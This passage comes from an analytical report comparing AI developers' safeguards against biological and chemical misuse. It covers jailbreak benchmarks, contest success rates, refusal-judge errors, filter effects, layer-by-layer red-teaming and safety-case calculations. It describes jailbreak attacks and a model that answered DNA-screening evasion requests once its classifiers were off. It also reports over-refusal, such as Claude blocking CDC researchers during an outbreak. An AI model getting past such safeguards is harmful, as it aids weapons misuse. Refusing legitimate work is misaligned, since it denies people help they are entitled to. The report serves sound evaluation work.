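where n is the number of models, m is the average number per developer, and ρ measures how alike one developer's models are, from 0 to 1. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. If ρ were 0.8, those would count as about 12 independent models, and if it were 0.2, as about 28. The similarity is far from complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous questions, but the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%.

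All these calculations concern how many developers have strong safeguards now, but FAR.AI's larger claim is about how many could have them. Counting resistant models cannot show whether a company with weak safeguards is unable to do better or has not tried.

### Broader comparisons

Developers have mostly measured safety privately and against their own standards, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complained in 2026. But several public comparisons now cover many more models than FAR.AI's.

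Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical and biological misuse, with jailbreaks of one or several turns. It collects attacks through public contests, in which people adapt their attempts to models whose names they can't see, and it keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The newest results, from November 2026, are:

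| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's Astra is about four times as hard to jailbreak as Google's Neon in chemistry and twice as hard in biology. But even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, 50 attempts could succeed on up to half of the requests. In a contest that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

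The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December lists 56 models. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques, and it covers weapons, hacking, self-harm and child safety. The score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters. It runs open-weight models without added filters, as an attacker could. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to what an attacker would face, but a poor one to which company trains its models best. It doesn't yet include more sophisticated attacks.

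Neither comparison is organised by developer, but *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives an average safety score out of 100 for each of nine companies. The researchers took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded each in several ways, placed it in an invented agent task, and scored how safely 18 models responded. Anthropic scored 73.5, OpenAI 67.5, SpaceXAI 59.6, Z.ai 59.3, Google 50.9, Alibaba 48.3, Meta 33.9, DeepSeek 31.6 and Mistral 17.9.

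Open-weight models generally do badly. In the BioTIER study, the best of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the hazardous questions. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also came last in a new comparison of how models behave as agents.

### Why the rankings disagree

Most of these comparisons put Anthropic at or near the top and Mistral and DeepSeek near the bottom, but the order in between depends on the test. The table shows FAR.AI's count of successful random attacks, the share of hazardous biology questions each company's model refused in Marshall and colleagues' test, and two of Emmerson and colleagues' scores. The studies did not always test the same model from each company, though FAR.AI and Marshall and colleagues both tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

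| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 0 | 0 | 63 | 18 |
| Hazardous biology questions refused, May 2026 | 94.9% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 45.5% |
| Hazardous biology questions refused, 2 July 2026 | 95.0% | 52.3% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| Safety score for weapons (out of 100) | 85.7 | 82.4 | 65.4 | 60.9 |
| Safety score for cyberattacks (out of 100) | 73.3 | 67.9 | 71.2 | 52.3 |

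FAR.AI found SpaceXAI's model easier to jailbreak than Google's, but SpaceXAI has better safety scores. In biology, the two companies' rankings reversed within weeks. OpenAI's biology figures are for GPT-5.5, which answered almost half of the hazardous questions in July. OpenAI's zero in the first row is for its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The change of model may explain part of that contrast, but the two tests also measure different things. Marshall and colleagues asked plain questions, so they measured which questions each developer lets its model answer. FAR.AI measured how hard it is to make a model answer questions it is meant to refuse. Marshall and colleagues would let verified researchers ask 149 of the 398 questions, and OpenAI may think that ordinary users can have some of the answers too. A developer can let its model answer many of these questions and still make it hard to jailbreak,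 while a stricter model may be easy to jailbreak.

The judge can also create a false difference between models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored answers by looking for standard refusal phrases. Attacks seemed to succeed 16.8% of the time on Llama 3 and 40.8% on Llama 3.1. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so the program counted refusals with curly ones as successes. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 answers were refusals of this kind, which explains most of the gap. Nobody has yet properly checked the second judge against human labels either.

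A score that combines refusals and helpfulness depends on how much weight each gets. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of BioTIER's hazardous questions and answered 57% of the harmless ones, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered about 98%. In a simple weighted average, Opus scores higher only if refusals get more than about two-thirds of the weight.

Blocks by a provider's filter can also make scores misleading. Scale Labs publishes FORTRESS, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis adapted for its index. In the original version, a blocked harmful request counts as harmless, but a blocked harmless request does not count as a refusal, so a service that blocked everything would get a perfect score on both measures. Artificial Analysis may count these blocks differently in its version.

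Averages also hide a model's worst behaviour. When Emmerson and colleagues scored each item by the least safe of a model's responses, the 18 models lost between 14 and 37 points and some changed places. An attacker who can reword a request cares more about the worst response than the average one. Users of the dashboard can also lower the scores of more capable models, because their mistakes could do more harm:

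score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight the user gives to capability. Suppose a more capable model has s = 80 and c = 60, and a less capable one has s = 60 and c = 20. With w at 0, the more capable model leads by 80 to 60. With w at 0.5, the less capable one leads by 69 to 57. The right order depends on whether the user wants to know how well a company has protected its model or how much danger remains.

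### Tests that would show whether defences transfer

The most direct test would be to attack one developer's model before and after the developer adopted a defence from elsewhere. Google unintentionally came close to providing such a test. Between May and 2 July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for hazardous biology questions rose by 28 percentage points, while its answer rate for harmless ones changed by no more than about two. The model itself made all the refusals in May, but by July almost all were blocks from Google's service, so Google had probably added a filter or made one stricter.

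The new filter may explain why Gemini resisted the biology attacks in FAR.AI's comparison, published at the end of July. In that comparison, Google's system blocked almost every plain biology request early. If the filter was responsible, a company fixed a serious weakness within weeks with little effect on harmless users, as Premise 3 predicts. But nobody seems to have run the same jailbreaks on the May version, and Google may have designed the filter without copying anyone.

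A planned version of this test would also follow a developer that changed nothing, because scores can drift for other reasons. The effect of the defence is then

(adopter after − adopter before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the comparison, the estimate for Google is 28.0 − 0.1 = 27.9 points. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 would be poor comparisons because their scores fell by 15 and 12 points and their safeguards seem to have changed too. The test would also need several adopters. Niloy and Rahaman found that rewording each request before the model saw it cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 from 45% to 5% but did not help Mistral's model. They used only 20 prompts per model and the faulty judge, so their result supports little beyond the need to test each defence on each model.

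Removing one layer at a time would show which defences are worth copying. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a small public example. OpenAI supplied versions of the model with different biological safeguards switched off, and SecureBio asked each one to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use. The system refused every request with all safeguards on, but the model refused only 2.1% with the classifiers off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused everything in the same test.

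SecureBio found that the model itself had almost stopped refusing its requests, which a test of the finished product, with its classifiers running, would have missed. Within about a week of SecureBio's first findings, OpenAI provided a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio sent these requests without jailbreaks, so the test shows whether each layer was present, not how well it would withstand an attack.

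Adaptive tests are fair only if attackers get the same time, money and information for each model. Testers also need to keep the attacks secret until they have scored every model, or a developer could train against them. Gray Swan's contests come closest to meeting these conditions, but Gray Swan reports success per attempt, and an attempt could be ten seconds of a beginner's time or an hour of an expert's. The British government's testers are more skilled, but they have not published results for several companies' models under equal conditions.

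Every such result should come with the rate of mistaken refusals and the cost of running the defence. Marshall and colleagues publish the rates of correct and mistaken refusals, and Anthropic has published all three measures for its own classifiers, but no public comparison of companies appears to include cost. Mistaken refusals can seriously affect a few people. For example, The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

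GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including how often the safeguards raise false alarms and how easily people can get past them. It also recommends a separate report for each major way of offering a model, because a company may protect its public chatbot differently from its service for vetted customers.

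SecureBio has begun testing many models regularly, as its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, with almost no change in its refusals of hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Filters outside the models caused both changes. A certificate issued at launch would have been out of date for either model. A new version can also be easier to jailbreak than the old one, as Fable 5.1 was on most subjects. SecureBio's runs use plain questions, so there is not yet an equally regular public record of resistance to jailbreaks in biology.

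Data on real misuse are the scarcest. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such cases show that the concern is real, but the number of detected cases can rise because misuse has increased or because detection has improved.

A developer with two separate detection methods could estimate how many cases it misses. If one method finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 20 cases are found by both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two methods have found 50 different cases, so about ten remain undetected. If both methods tend to catch the same obvious cases, the true total is higher.

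### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is good enough. Engineers in fields such as defence use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and describes two kinds of safety case that address misuse. Developers can argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm, or they can accept that it is and rely on the safeguards.

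*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary developer. The safety case is meant to show that the model adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who follow one particular route to large-scale harm.

The developer first hires people to attack the safeguards and records how long each of them takes to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It doesn't ban their accounts, but adds the time that a ban would have cost them, which a separate team estimates. It then converts the delay into a change in risk. If an attacker sends Q requests a day to an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes an extra E(r) days, then

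p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days. In words, the attacker gets the same help as before, but later. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers are willing to spend.

As an invented example, suppose that ten people a year make an attempt, and each needs 100 answers from the model for a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 50 days, and 40% of the people are willing to spend that long, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. If safeguards add 100 days and only 5% are willing to spend 150 days, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year. If there would have been 0.02 successes a year without the model, then the model adds 0.03 a year with safeguards and 0.38 without them.

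A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy would reduce the extra time to almost nothing. So the developer in the example keeps paying people to attack the model after release, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice. In one simulation, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would keep the risk below the limit.

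The safety case breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or undermine. One is that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. A secret blind spot like the one Marshall and colleagues found would count against that claim. Another is that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the released product, so SecureBio's tests of several configurations are relevant. The developer also has to show that the attackers in its tests are more skilled than the novices it worries about, and that the safeguards will stay effective. A fall in refusals like Grok 4.7's should prompt a new assessment.

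Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack or how long they will persist, and cautious guesses about every input could make a fairly safe model look dangerous. The method also works best for slow projects. It would be hard to apply to attacks that need only a few answers, such as some cyberattacks or a project by an expert who lacks one step, because the developer would have no time to respond.

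Separate safety cases also can't simply be added up to cover the industry. Each developer compares the risk with its model to the risk without it, when everyone else's models are still available. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions in BioTIER, though Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. As with the severity scales for jailbreaks, one company's weak safeguards make every other model look less dangerous, so all the companies could meet their own limits while the total risk stayed high. A case for the whole field would have to compare today's risk with the risk if none of these models existed, and include open-weight models, which no developer can repair or withdraw within a month.
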